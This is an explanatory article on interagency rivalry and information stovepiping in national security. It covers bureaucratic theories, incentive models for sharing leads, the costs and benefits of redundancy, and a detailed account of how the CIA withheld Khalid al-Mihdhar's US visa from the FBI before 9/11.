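# Interagency rivalry and stovepiping in responses to shared security threats

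## What stovepiping and agency rivalry are

Stovepiping and interagency rivalry are two common explanations for security failures in which several agencies together know enough to prevent an attack but none of them acts. In an invented example, a foreign intelligence service learns that a man overseas, who occasionally raises funds for a militant group, has wired a small sum to a cousin in a harbor city. Such transfers between relatives are common, so the officer files the report. In the harbor city, a landlord calls the national investigative bureau about the cousin, a new tenant who has paid cash for one month's use of a boathouse beside the ferry terminal. An agent finds no criminal record and closes the matter. The city police record the theft of four ferry-crew uniforms and a witness's account of the thief driving off toward the boathouses. Each report looks harmless by itself, but anyone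 who read all three together would warn the ferry company.

### The terms

Stovepiping can mean that information moves up through one agency, from collector to supervisor to director, without reaching other agencies, as smoke rises through a pipe with no side openings. This happened in the ferry case. The word can also mean that a report reaches a president or minister without the usual checks by analysts. An agency can have either problem without the other.

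Turf is the tasks, powers, budget and standing that an agency treats as its own. Information hoarding means holding back information that another agency needs, by choice or habit. A seam is a boundary between two institutions where neither sees the whole threat or where it is unclear who must act.

American officials were using most of this vocabulary in 2004, when the 9/11 Commission published its report. Donald Rumsfeld, then secretary of defense, told the commissioners that the armed services had learned to operate jointly only because each had to "give up some of their turf and authorities and prerogatives". He wondered whether civilian agencies should now do the same. In *How to Do It?*, the report's chapter on reorganizing the government, the commissioners agreed with him but also explained why stovepipes are so hard to remove. They compared the agencies to stoves with a legal and political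 right to "cast-iron pipes of their own". The head of the CIA commands its people overseas, the secretary of defense will not let others convey orders to military forces, and the Justice Department decides whether to seek arrest warrants. Each guards that authority for understandable reasons and needs its own intelligence staff to use it well.

### Why states divide security work

If division causes so much trouble, a single large agency might seem the obvious cure. States have several reasons to avoid one.

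Specialization is the most obvious cause of stovepiping. Recruiting a spy and breaking a cipher take different people, training and equipment. During the Cold War, as the 9/11 Commission noted, each American agency concentrated on its own mission and shared what it learned through formal reports. This was good enough for counting thousands of Soviet tanks and missiles, whose numbers changed over years. It worked much less well against small groups that could cross several countries in a week.

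Civil liberties are another reason. *Counterterrorism Evolves*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, describes how US congressional investigators in the 1970s exposed the FBI's domestic intelligence work. The Bureau had run a covert action program from 1956 to 1971 against domestic organizations and eventually dissidents, spied on political figures including Martin Luther King Jr., and authorized unlawful wiretaps. The CIA and Army intelligence had helped it inside the country, sometimes on doubtful legal grounds. The share of Americans with a "highly favorable" view of the FBI fell from 84 to 37 percent. New guidelines followed in 1976, and some limits on domestic intelligence work remain. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *CLPO Information Paper on 2008 Revision to EO 12333* lists restrictions on CIA electronic surveillance inside the United States and on physical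 searches there by intelligence agencies other than the FBI.

Secrecy matters too, because a report can expose the person who supplied it, and every additional reader adds to the risk. Divided agencies also check one another's power. The commissioners wanted far more central direction, but they conceded that their own main proposal, a national center to plan counterterrorism work across the government, might concentrate too much power in one place.

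### Who does what in the United States

*Executive Order 12333* (1981), which President George W. Bush last amended substantially in 2008, sets out the official division of labor among the agencies. The table combines that division with the Commission's account of how the agencies work.

| Body | Main work | Limits and position |
|---|---|---|
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | Collects intelligence abroad, analyzes reports of every kind, conducts covert action that the president approves | Has no internal security functions inside the United States |
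| Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | Investigates terrorism and espionage at home, makes arrests | Belongs to the Justice Department; works under specific statutes, with no general grant of authority |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Intercepts and analyzes foreign communications, makes and breaks codes | Belongs to the Defense Department; other agencies need a delegation to do signals intelligence |
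| Armed services | Train and equip forces, collect intelligence for military needs | Supply forces to joint commanders, who direct operations in the field |
| Department of Homeland Security | Secures borders and transportation, studies weak points at home | Dates from after the 2001 attacks |
| States and cities | Run most police forces and emergency services | Stand outside the federal chain of command |

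The table shows several boundaries between agencies' responsibilities. Under the order, the FBI's director coordinates secret collection from human sources inside the country and the CIA's director coordinates it outside, so responsibility for a suspect who flies into or out of the country can pass from one to the other in a few hours. Another boundary separates federal agencies from state and local police. To work across it, the FBI uses Joint Terrorism Task Forces, local squads that include police officers and staff from other agencies. The FBI first tried one in New York in 1980 and had 34 by September 2001, although many state and local departments believed they had little to gain from assigning someone full time.

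The director of national intelligence, a post that Congress created after the 2001 attacks, oversees what are now 18 intelligence agencies. Agency heads must give the director access to all intelligence relevant to national security, unless the law, the president or the attorney general makes an exception. But the director cannot override the legal responsibilities of cabinet secretaries, and a secretary who objects to a directive can take the matter to the president. Steven Cash, a former CIA and Homeland Security official, recalled in WVIA's *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (2026), an NPR story, that colleagues used to joke that the new director would get only a deputy, a conference table with 18 chairs and an excellent coffee machine. The office grew quickly and drew complaints that it did not work as intended, and President Trump's cuts have since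 shrunk it.

The director may also hold other posts. The 9/11 Commission complained that the earlier post of intelligence chief combined three jobs and that no recent holder had managed all of them. In November 2026 the current director, Jay Clayton, was also chairing the White House's Super Intelligence Force and serving as acting national cyber director, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*.

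European states divide some of these responsibilities differently. Britain and Germany, for example, give domestic intelligence to a service that cannot arrest people, whereas the FBI both gathers intelligence and makes arrests. The European Union's treaties leave national security to each member state, so Europol, the EU's police agency, supports national investigators and cannot arrest anyone itself.

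### Five causes that look alike

Rivalry is one of five causes that can keep a warning from reaching another agency, and it is the one outsiders tend to blame. The ferry case can illustrate all five if we suppose that, after the uniforms are stolen, the city police ask the investigative bureau whether it knows anything about the boathouses.

| Cause | Why the bureau keeps the landlord's report | What happens when the police ask |
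|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | A supervisor wants the bureau to make any arrest | The bureau refuses, although the rules allow it to answer |
| Legal bar | A statute forbids passing on such reports | The bureau refuses and cites the statute |
| Secrecy rule | The report carries a marking that limits its readers | The bureau will tell only officers with the right clearance |
| Overload | The report lies in a pile of several hundred | The bureau is willing to help and cannot find it |
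| No one assigned | No officer has the job of watching the terminal | Probably nobody asks in the first place |

The remedy depends on the cause. A new computer system can help when reports get lost in a pile, but if a supervisor is holding them back to get the credit, the agency may have to replace the supervisor.

J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director until his death in 1972, "jealously guarded" its domestic portfolio, in the words of the 9/11 Commission. Theories of bureaucracy disagree about why officials behave this way. The Straits Times' *‘Little lily pads’*, a Reuters report based on eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter, describes two recent examples of rivalry. In 2025, during a feud with the office of the director of national intelligence, the CIA stopped co-writing assessments with the National Intelligence Council, the group in that office that combines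 the agencies' views. A CIA spokesperson replied that the agency "participates fully" in the council's process. According to the same report, the FBI withheld some intelligence from the National Counterterrorism Center for several weeks in late 2025, after the center's staff tried to look into the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. FBI leaders told the center's head that he was exceeding his authority. Two former officials gave this account and the FBI did not comment on it, so the motive is hard to judge. The 9/11 Commission had proposed the center to deal with transnational terrorist groups, so the FBI may have had a fair legal point and also wanted to protect its territory.

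Legal bars are easier to document, but officials often believe in bars that do not exist. In 1978 Congress put intelligence surveillance inside the United States under a special court, and in 1995 the Justice Department issued procedures that required sharing the results with criminal prosecutors and regulated how to do it. According to the Commission, officials misunderstood the procedures almost at once. A Justice Department office took sole control of the sharing, a role the procedures did not give it, and threatened to stop taking the FBI's warrant requests to the court if it lost that control. FBI agents came to believe that they could share nothing from such surveillance with colleagues on criminal cases, and later that they could share no intelligence with them at all. The resulting barrier, known as "the wall", began with a real statute but was also in good part the result of caution,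 rumor and one office's claim to territory.

Secrecy rules work through markings and clearances. Before 2001 the NSA put notices on its reports related to Osama bin Laden, requiring recipients to get approval before showing the contents to criminal investigators or prosecutors. Such notices rest on the need-to-know principle, which requires people to show a reason for access, whatever their clearance. In the ferry case, the police could hardly show a reason to see a report they did not suspect existed.

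Overload occurs when agencies have more information than they can process, so some goes unused even if no one refuses to share it. Before 2001, the FBI had a backlog of untranslated intercepts and no reports officers to condense agents' interview records into a form others could find and use. Its analysts often got access to files because they knew people on the squads that held them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, had 12 terrorist suspects on its "no-fly" list, while a State Department list had some 60,000 names. The FAA had access to part of the longer list but apparently found the data too difficult to use. More sharing can make overload worse. The commissioners found that after the attacks, officials were circulating practically every reported threat, however dubious, and some reached the president.

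The last cause, and the one the 9/11 Commission stressed most, is that no one is responsible for a job. In the missed opportunities the Commission reviewed, no one was firmly in charge of the case, with the power to draw intelligence from across the government and assign tasks. The commissioners quoted an old remark about Pearl Harbor: "responsibility so poorly defined or so ambiguously delegated that action gets lost". Staff may not even know that a task is theirs. Border inspectors told the Commission they had been unaware that their checks of passengers' names against a watchlist were partly meant to find terrorists. Adding offices does not settle who is responsible, since by 2004 at least four separate units in Washington were analyzing terrorism.

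### Raw and finished intelligence

Raw intelligence is a report as collected, such as an intercepted call or an informant's account of a meeting, before analysts have assessed the source and compared the report with other evidence. Finished intelligence is an assessment that analysts have written from many reports and then reviewed. To produce it, they translate and sort the raw material and ask whether each source could have known what he claims to know, whether his earlier reports have proved accurate, and who gains if he is believed.

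Stovepiping can mean giving a leader raw intelligence before anyone has checked it. According to *repeating intel blunders* (2003), a commentary hostile to the Bush administration, intelligence is analyzed first "to prevent raw intelligence from getting to people who would be misled". Stalin is an extreme example of such a reader. An article in Noema describes him as acting as his own intelligence chief. He dismissed Churchill's warnings of the German invasion, which came from British codebreaking, as disinformation, and after 1941 raw reports about his new allies fed his suspicion of them.

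Agencies need to share raw reports early with analysts in other agencies who can test and combine them. None of the three facts in the ferry case would have been included in a finished assessment, so agencies that exchange only finished work would never have put them together. The danger is in sending raw reports straight to leaders, who have little time to test them.

### The tasks of a joint response

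The ferry case broke down at the very beginning. Had the warning got through, the agencies would have faced further tasks, which overlap in practice but fall roughly in this order:

1. Passing the warning on, to another agency at home or to a government abroad.
2. Checking it before leaders act on it.
3. Deciding who may see it. Agencies protect secrets by compartmentation, dividing them so that each person sees only the part the job requires, and someone has to judge when a secret must travel further.
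4. Deciding who commands. Armed forces usually want unity of command, in which all forces answer to one commander. Civilian agencies and local governments more often have to make do with unity of effort, in which separate organizations work to one plan without a common superior on the spot. Governments may also name a lead agency in advance to direct the response or one part of it.
5. Repairing the system after a failure, by changing its laws, its incentives or the agencies themselves.

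## Why agencies withhold information and compete

In the ferry case, a supervisor who holds back the landlord's report so that the bureau can make any arrest is acting as a rival of the police. To change his behavior, an investigator has to find out what he gains from it. If he hopes for a promotion, promoting people for sharing information might persuade him to share. It would do little to persuade a supervisor who fears that the police will take over cases his bureau has always handled.

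Since the 1960s, economists and political scientists have offered several theories of what such officials want. Before applying them, the investigator should check that the agency is able to share information. *Why Organizations Fail* (Garicano and Rayo, 2016) traces failures to people either not wanting to act in the organization's interests or lacking the information to do so. *We're all Smarter than Any One of Us*, a paper on joint task forces in Bosnia and northern Iraq, likewise separates a lack of will from a lack of capability. A simple test is to ask for one named file. If the staff find it quickly but decline to send it, and cite no rule or one that does not apply, the investigator should ask about motives.

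### Territory, autonomy and budgets

The economist Anthony Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, gave an early account of why agencies fight over turf. He assumed that officials act out of self-interest at least part of the time, and proposed that each agency tries to "stake out, defend, and expand" a territory of policy. Because an agency's work depends on what other agencies do, the borders of its territory are unclear and keep moving, and it struggles over them constantly. Downs thought this struggle could be rational. For example, the police might arrest one suspect over stolen uniforms while a bureau was still trying to learn who else was involved, and a bureau that controlled the case could prevent that.

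One sign of territorial behavior is that an agency shares information readily on subjects no other agency claims but becomes guarded where claims overlap. Open quarrels are a less reliable sign, because Downs also expected agencies to avoid fights by ignoring each other, even when their policies affected one another. Two agencies that work on the same threat but never write to each other may be avoiding such a fight.

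Downs's theory also suggests an innocent reason for obstruction. He argued that requests for a free service rise until they exhaust the agency that supplies it, which then limits them through long delays, demands for favors and lengthy forms. Information is usually free to the agency that asks for it. The agency supplying it is probably rationing its time if everyone who asks, including its own field offices, faces the same form and the same six-week wait, but rationing doesn't explain obstacles that only one rival faces.

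Motives also differ among the people inside an agency. Downs called officials who seek power, income and prestige "climbers" and those who want security and convenience "conservers". "Advocates" judge fairly between proposals inside their own organization but take its side against outsiders. The supervisor in the ferry case could be any of these. A climber might share the report if he were personally credited with the arrest. A conserver would want written assurance that sharing it would not get him into trouble, and an advocate would want the bureau to get the credit, whoever made the call.

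The political scientist James Q. Wilson, who studied the FBI, thought agencies want autonomy more than growth. Ellison (1995) explains in *A conceptual framework for analyzing bureaucratic politics and autonomy* that Wilson meant undisputed control of their own field, with few rivals and few political constraints. Growth can reduce autonomy, since new responsibilities bring new overseers and interest groups. Wilson thought individual detectives also want autonomy. The New York Sun's *James Q. Wilson Offers Warning On Mueller & Co* quotes him as saying that a detective "wants, above all else, to be left alone and to be backed up". Sharing a file makes it harder to be left alone, because its readers can question how the detective is running the case or ask to join it.

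Ellison lists three signs that an agency is defending its autonomy: it avoids control by elected officials, refuses to share or give up programs, and turns down tasks that would distract from its main work. The third sign best distinguishes Wilson's theory from Downs's, because an agency trying to expand its territory should want new tasks. J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of drug enforcement because agents would have had to work undercover among criminals, increasing the risk of corruption and scandal. The Department of Agriculture tried for years to hand the food stamp program to another department, even though the program made up two-thirds of its budget, according to a review of Wilson's book *Bureaucracy* by the policy consultant davekasten.

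An agency of this kind may also avoid receiving information, because if it accepts a warning about the ferry terminal, it may have to guard the terminal. According to SecurityInfoWatch (2006), Stanford organizations scholar Roderick Kramer found that American agencies before September 2001 hoarded information to become "informational gatekeepers" and passed the politically awkward problem of terrorism to someone else.

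The economist William Niskanen argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that officials try to enlarge their budgets because their pay, reputation and power tend to grow with the budget. They can get more money than they need because they know what their work costs and the legislature does not. An agency with this motive would hold back a lead that might make a rival agency look useful when budgets are set. It would also be vague about its own performance. Stockfisch (1976), in *Analysis of Bureaucratic Behavior*, noted that officials have less reason to study how their agency works if outsiders could use the findings to cut its budget. An intelligence service that has never counted how many of its reports anyone used would fit this pattern, though poor management could also be the reason.

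The budget theory has held up worst of the three. The political scientists Miller and Moe modeled the bargaining between an agency and a legislature and found that even officials who want the largest possible budget do not necessarily get too much money. The outcome depended more on how the legislature organized itself and oversaw the agency. The food stamp case also fits Niskanen's theory poorly, as does Wilson's observation that the armed services have accepted smaller budgets in return for less supervision from the Pentagon.

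### Bargaining officials and weak agencies

These theories treat an agency as having a single aim. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, and the work of Morton Halperin, who had served in the Pentagon, instead describe government decisions as the result of bargaining among officials whose aims only partly agree. These officials can trade information or withhold it. A department head who wants the ferries to keep running might bring the harbor police's reassuring report to the meeting and leave an alarming one in the office.

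If an agency circulates reports that support its position within a day but takes three weeks over the others, and the gap is widest just before a decision, its officials are probably using the reports to win an argument. It is also good evidence of bargaining if an official argues the opposite case after moving to another department. But almost any decision can be described afterwards as a bargain, so an investigator should write down in advance which reports each side would want to delay, and then check the dates. *Rethinking Allison's Models*, published more than 20 years after Allison first set out his ideas, found that Allison's book was still heavily cited, but it criticized the logic of the book's models.

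In *Flawed by Design* (1999), Amy Zegart argued that American national security agencies are often weak because existing agencies helped to design them. When Congress and President Truman created the CIA in 1947, the military departments wanted to protect their own intelligence units, and the new agency got the job of coordinating them without the power to make them cooperate. Members of Congress had little reason to object, since few voters cared how intelligence agencies worked.

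On this account, the people now in charge may be willing to help, but the office that needs the information cannot demand it. To find evidence of this, an investigator would search the law's drafting history for a power that was in an early draft but later removed, and for the agency that asked for the removal. The right of cabinet secretaries to appeal to the president against the director of national intelligence would be a good place to start.

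### What a lead is worth to the agency that holds it

In *Intelligence Failures*, Garicano and Posner (2005) applied the economics of organizations to intelligence agencies, examining the September 11 attacks and the mistaken belief that Iraq still had weapons of mass destruction. Nathan Sales, a law professor, used similar reasoning in *Share and Share Alike* to explain why sharing had improved so little after almost a decade of reform. He argued that Congress and the president had removed legal barriers and urged agencies to cooperate, but had left the agencies' incentives largely unchanged. An agency that shares a report loses some control over it, and a competitor may get the credit from policymakers for the results.

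This can stop an agency from sharing information even when sharing would benefit society overall. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agency holds a lead with a 2 percent chance of mattering. If the lead does matter, sharing it will avert harm worth 1,000, so the expected benefit is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. The agency loses 5 in staff time and risk to its source if it shares. Society's average net gain from sharing is therefore 20 − 5 = 15.

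The agency bears the whole cost, however, and gets only part of the credit. If it keeps 10 percent of the credit, it expects 0.10 × 20 = 2, which is less than 5, so it withholds the lead. If it keeps 30 percent, it expects 6 and shares. The break-even point is 25 percent. In general, the agency shares when

credit kept × chance that the lead matters × harm averted > cost of sharing.

This also predicts which leads an agency will withhold. An agency that keeps 10 percent of the credit will share only leads with more than a 5 percent chance of mattering, because 0.10 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 5. Society would benefit from sharing anything above 0.5 percent. The agency therefore withholds leads between 0.5 and 5 percent, a range that likely includes a landlord's call about a cash-paying tenant. So the agency can reliably pass on urgent warnings and still withhold most of the weaker leads that another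 agency might have connected. An investigator who looks only at urgent warnings will miss this withholding.

Blame matters as much as credit. Suppose a shared lead also has a 1 percent chance of leaking, and a leak would mean a loss of 300 for the agency. That raises the expected loss from sharing by 3, to 8, and now even the agency that keeps 30 percent of the credit withholds the lead. Superiors usually notice a leak, but they seldom notice a failure to share, because 98 of every 100 such leads would not have mattered.

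More credit and more sharing do not always help. Sims and Gallucci (2010), in *Action, not sharing, is key to intelligence gathering*, warned that sharing has drawbacks and that people drop or garble information as they pass it on, as in the children's game of Telephone. In the illustration, if 20 agencies receive the lead and each spends 1 on reading it, the total cost is 25 and sharing leaves society worse off. Sending the lead only to the two or three agencies most likely to recognize it would be better.

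### When two agencies should do the same job

In his 1969 paper *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, the political scientist Martin Landau defended overlap between agencies, which reformers often treat as waste and a cause of turf fights. His central argument, taken from the mathematician John von Neumann, was that engineers can build a reliable system from unreliable parts if they add enough redundancy, and that each extra part multiplies the gain (quoted in Acquisition Talk, *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable*, 2022). Downs had made the related point that leaders need more than one channel of information because their subordinates distort what they pass upward.

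Suppose two agencies look for the same threats and each misses 30 percent of them. If their errors are independent, both will miss a given threat 0.30 × 0.30 = 9 percent of the time. A third such agency would reduce that to 2.7 percent.

But agencies often make the same mistakes. Suppose that in half of all cases, whatever misleads one agency also misleads the other, while in the remaining half they err independently. Both now miss

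0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 9% = 19.5%

of threats, more than twice as many as before. A third agency with the same weakness would reduce this only to about 16 percent, and no number of agencies could bring it below 15 percent. Engineers know this limit well. A NASA paper, *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, states that redundancy cannot push the chance of failure below the chance of an event that disables every part at once. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) add that the failures of redundant parts are rarely independent, and that identical parts are the cheapest to design but share any errors in the design. Even so, a backup usually does some good. Jonathan Bendor, who studied public transport planning in American cities in *Parallel Systems* (1985), likewise argued that overlap can help when failures are partly linked.

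Anyone defending an overlap should therefore ask what the agencies have in common. Their analysts may have trained at the same school or use the same watchlist, and several of their reports may come from one source. Sharing can also make errors less independent, because an analyst who has read a colleague's conclusion is likely to lean toward it. Agencies can reduce this problem by exchanging raw reports early and withholding their conclusions until each has written its own.

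Overlap can also make people careless. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) argued that extra guards at nuclear sites may each relax because they expect the others to be watching. If each of our two agencies missed 55 percent of threats because it relied on the other, 30.25 percent would get past both even if their errors were independent. That is slightly more than one careful agency would miss alone.

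More watchers also mean more false alarms. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, points out that fallible people accept some bad ideas and reject some good ones, and that reducing one kind of error can increase the other. Suppose two agencies each detect 70 percent of real threats and wrongly raise the alarm in 10 percent of harmless cases, and their errors are independent. If an alarm from either agency is enough, leaders will receive false alarms in 19 percent of harmless cases. If both must agree, that falls to 1 percent, but the government will miss 51 percent of real threats. Garicano and Posner examined both kinds of error, a missed threat before September 11 and a false alarm over Iraq.

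None of this would have helped in the ferry case. Redundancy works when each agency could detect the threat alone, but in that case each agency held a different piece of the information. A second police force investigating the uniform theft would have had no more reason than the first to suspect the cousin.

### Telling the explanations apart

Some of the best evidence comes from comparing countries. In *Why inter-agency operations break down* (2016), Frank Foley compared American and British counterterrorism, using interviews with officials in both countries. He reasoned that agencies in both presumably like to expand, yet turf wars had been rare among British agencies since 2001, so self-interest alone could not explain the American ones. He attributed the difference to institutions and routines, which he also described in an article for Good Authority (2016). In the United States, powerful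 congressional committees each want the agencies they oversee to have a part in counterterrorism, so missions overlap. Britain gives a few agencies distinct missions and sets out how they must work together. Officers at MI5, the domestic intelligence service, can assign tasks to police operatives as well as their own, and a joint group decides when to arrest suspects.

When agencies rely on personal contacts to share information, a warning can be lost even though no official wants to keep it secret. In 2008 and 2009 the FBI was investigating an American Army major, Nidal Hasan, over his emails to Anwar al-Awlaki, who was known for inciting terrorism. The Bureau tended to share such cases with the Defense Department informally, and this time it did not tell the department's counterintelligence officials, who were better placed to judge the danger. Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas,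 in November 2009. An investigator studying this case should ask whom the FBI agents would normally have called and whether anyone had a duty to call.

Foley's comparison is strong evidence against the claim that turf wars are inevitable. It is weaker evidence against Wilson, because British agencies have less to fight over: they already have the undisputed fields of work that Wilson thought all agencies want. It is also compatible with Zegart's argument, since someone had to draw those boundaries. The two countries also differ in size and in the number of their agencies. Foley noted that overlap causes operational problems whatever the motive. For example, two services may each try to place an informant in the same group, which makes the group more likely to notice.

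Several theories can usually explain a single refusal to share information. An investigator learns more by checking records of how the agency has behaved when its interests conflicted, and by looking for evidence for and against each theory.

| Explanation | Where to look | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Territory (Downs) | Requests on disputed and undisputed subjects | The agency is equally guarded about both |
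| Autonomy (Wilson) | Tasks and money that others have offered it | It gladly accepts unfamiliar work and closer supervision |
| Budget (Niskanen) | Budget requests and testimony | It tries to give away well-funded programs |
| Bargaining (Allison, Halperin) | Dates of reports before major decisions | Helpful and unhelpful reports arrive equally fast |
| Design by rivals (Zegart) | Early drafts of the founding law | The office has the power to demand information and does not use it |
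| Credit and cost (Sales) | Rules for awards, promotion and discipline | New rules on credit and blame make no difference |
| Routine (Foley) | Records of who contacted whom | A formal channel exists and staff refuse to use it |

Agencies with the same function are useful for testing whether managers mainly pursue resources or independence, because each agency could take over the other's work. Ellison's *Autonomy in Action* (1995) used rival water agencies around Denver to examine this question. The FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center also have overlapping functions, and their reported dispute over intelligence in late 2025 fits both Downs's and Wilson's theories but gives little support to Niskanen's. An investigator choosing between Downs and Wilson would want to know whether the FBI was also trying to take over some of the center's work or only trying to keep the center out of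 its own.

The CIA's reported break with the National Intelligence Council that year may need a different test. If the two resumed writing assessments together after a change of leaders, under the same laws and budgets, the quarrel would look more personal than any of these theories suggests.

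## Passing a warning between agencies: September 11

In January 2000 the CIA learned that a suspected al Qaeda member held a visa for the United States, but it did not tell the FBI for more than 19 months. The man, Khalid al-Mihdhar, and his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi were two of the five hijackers who crashed American Airlines Flight 77 into the Pentagon. People have blamed the delay on turf rivalry, legal restrictions, overload and deliberate concealment, and the records are good enough to test each explanation.

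The fullest account is the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2006). The review gives most of the officials pseudonyms, such as "Dwight" and "Michelle". It relies heavily on e-mails and computer logs of who had opened which message, because the people involved said they remembered almost nothing.

### The visa and the unsent report

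In late 1999, when American agencies feared attacks around the millennium, the NSA analyzed communications linked to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East. It learned that Nawaf, Khalid and Salem, members of an "operational cadre," planned to travel to Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia, in early January. The NSA's database held information that would have identified Nawaf as Nawaf al-Hazmi, but nobody asked the agency to search it. Salem was probably Hazmi's younger brother. The congressional Joint Inquiry Staff listed both brothers among the hijackers of Flight 77. The NSA sent its reporting to the CIA, FBI headquarters and the FBI's offices in Washington and New York.

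Michelle, a desk officer in the CIA's Bin Laden Unit, connected the travelers to al Qaeda, and the CIA identified Khalid as Mihdhar. Mihdhar reached Kuala Lumpur on January 5. The CIA obtained a copy of his passport, which contained a valid multiple-entry US visa, and learned that he had given New York as his destination when he applied for the visa.

The CIA used a standard form, the Central Intelligence Report (CIR), to pass such information to the FBI. At about 9:30 that morning Dwight, an FBI agent on detail to the CIA's Bin Laden Unit, began drafting one. He addressed it to two officials in the bin Laden unit at FBI headquarters and to the New York office, and included the visa, the planned destination and the intercepts. At about 4:00 p.m. Michelle added a note to the draft that read "pls hold off on CIR for now". She attributed the instruction to "John", a CIA officer and one of the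 Bin Laden Unit's two deputy chiefs.

About three hours later Michelle sent a long cable to several CIA stations, saying that Mihdhar's travel documents had gone "to the FBI for further investigation". She did not say who had passed them on, who had received them or how. She later told investigators that someone else must have told her this, but she did not know who. The cable was internal, so FBI headquarters never received it and could not correct it.

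Eight days after drafting the report, Dwight e-mailed John: "Is this a no go or should I remake it in some way". Investigators found no reply. In February he asked a contractor to delete several other drafts from the computer system but to save this one.

The two inspectors general who studied the case disagree about why the report stopped there. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) concluded that the report "apparently" had the wrong format or needed editing. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General thought the format was appropriate and could not determine the reason. John could have released the report, sent it back with corrections or let Dwight telephone the FBI while the wording was being fixed. If he did order the hold, he could also have given a reason and an end date.

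The CIA did tell the FBI about the Malaysia meeting. "James", a CIA officer on detail to FBI headquarters, briefed two supervisors there on January 5 and 6. He recorded exactly what he had told them in an e-mail, in case the FBI later complained. He had opened cables about the visa and Dwight's draft, but did not mention the visa in the e-mail. Neither supervisor was a designated contact for the CIA, though James knew both from an earlier posting. The FBI put the news into its director's briefing but never entered it in a searchable system.

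The 9/11 Commission's *The Attack Looms* recounts that the surveillance team photographed Mihdhar with other suspects in Malaysia, but the CIA lost the group in Bangkok. In March 2000 CIA officers in Bangkok reported that Hazmi had flown on to Los Angeles on January 15. Another CIA office replied that it had read this "with interest". Nobody told the FBI or put Hazmi on an American watchlist. Mihdhar had been on the same flight, but no American agency discovered this until August 2001.

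### What the FBI's detailees could see

Four FBI employees worked in the Bin Laden Unit that January, and all could read the CIA's internal cables at their desks. *Two September 11 Hijackers*, the Justice Department review's chapter on the case, describes how differently they understood their jobs.

| Detailee | How the detailee understood the job | What the detailee opened |
|---|---|---|
| Eric, a deputy chief of the unit | Do the unit's work and mend its relations with the FBI's New York office | Dwight's draft |
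| Dwight, from the Washington office | Find leads on terrorist finance | Several cables about the visa |
| Mary, from the Washington office | Handle the subjects that CIA supervisors gave her | The cable claiming that the FBI had the documents, and two about the surveillance |
| Malcolm, from the New York office | Be New York's "eyes and ears" | Two cables about the visa, two about the surveillance, and Dwight's draft |

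Eric tried to read every incoming cable but found the volume overwhelming. Malcolm said nobody had given him specific duties and he chose which cables to read by their subject lines. Mary said the Malaysia meeting was another desk officer's responsibility. "Craig", who took over Eric's post in July 2000 after it had been vacant for six months, did not think reading the cables was his job.

The four FBI detailees in the unit needed the CIA's permission to pass on CIA information, even by telephone, though the FBI could easily have assumed that it would hear about anything important from them. Only supervisors could release a formal report. Eric, a supervisor, released five reports during his time in the unit but not this one, which he said he did not remember. The CIA Office of Inspector General found that managers of the Counterterrorist Center, to which the unit belonged, had never made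 clear what officers from other agencies were there to do.

The same investigators found that between January and March 2000, 50 to 60 people read at least one of six cables about the two men's travel. They included managers, analysts and junior employees, in Washington and overseas. None of them got either man onto the State Department's watchlist, although the center had reminded all CIA field offices in December 1999 of their duty to list suspected terrorists there.

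Several officers disputed what such figures prove. The FBI detailees said they often skimmed cables to see whether they had to act on them, so a log entry did not mean they had read all of a cable. John said supervisors did not normally open reports in draft, and the CIA has no record that he opened Dwight's. These are fair points about individuals, but they are less convincing for the group, because Dwight saw within hours of reading the cables that the FBI needed to know about the visa.

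### The wall

The wall between intelligence and criminal investigations rested partly on court rulings that surveillance under the special court's warrants had to be primarily to gather foreign intelligence. If prosecutors directed a case that used these warrants, a defendant could argue that the government had used the special court to get around the normal rules for a criminal search. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General traced some of this concern to the case of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer whom the FBI arrested in 1994 for spying for Moscow.

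By 2001 the wall between intelligence and criminal investigations ran through the FBI itself. The New York office classed its agents as either "intelligence" or "criminal". After learning of many errors in the FBI's warrant applications, the special court required anyone at the FBI who read material from the court's warrants to acknowledge in writing that criminal investigators could not see it without the court's approval. The CIA and NSA did not have to sign, but they had to mark any report to the FBI that drew on such material.

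The NSA marked all the counterterrorism reports it sent to the FBI as needing its permission before they could be shared with criminal agents. It said it marked all of them because sorting them would cause delays. By its own account, it answered requests for permission in one to five business days on average.

### The meeting of June 11, 2001

In October 2000 al Qaeda bombed the American destroyer *Cole* in Yemen, killing 17 sailors. The FBI's New York office ran the investigation as a criminal case and was looking for a man known as Khallad, who it believed had planned the attack. In January 2001 a source working for both the CIA and the FBI identified Khallad in a photograph from the Malaysia meeting. An FBI agent was present for much of the interview but did not share a language with the source, and the CIA officer apparently did not tell him about the identification.

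Cofer Black, who had headed the Counterterrorist Center, later testified that the FBI had access to this information from the beginning. The Justice Department's investigators disagreed, because neither the CIA officer nor the FBI agent mentioned the identification in detailed reports of the interview. The source was mistaken, and the man in the picture was Hazmi. Even so, the identification would have given the *Cole* investigators a reason to ask who else had been in Malaysia.

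John was by then on detail to FBI headquarters. In May 2001 he reopened the old cables, including the one about Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles, and wrote to a CIA analyst, "Peter", that "something bad was definitely up". He gave three of the Malaysia photographs to "Donna", an FBI headquarters analyst on the *Cole* case. She wrote Mihdhar's name on the back of one. John did not recall telling her about Khallad, because he had not confirmed the identification and thought it speculative.

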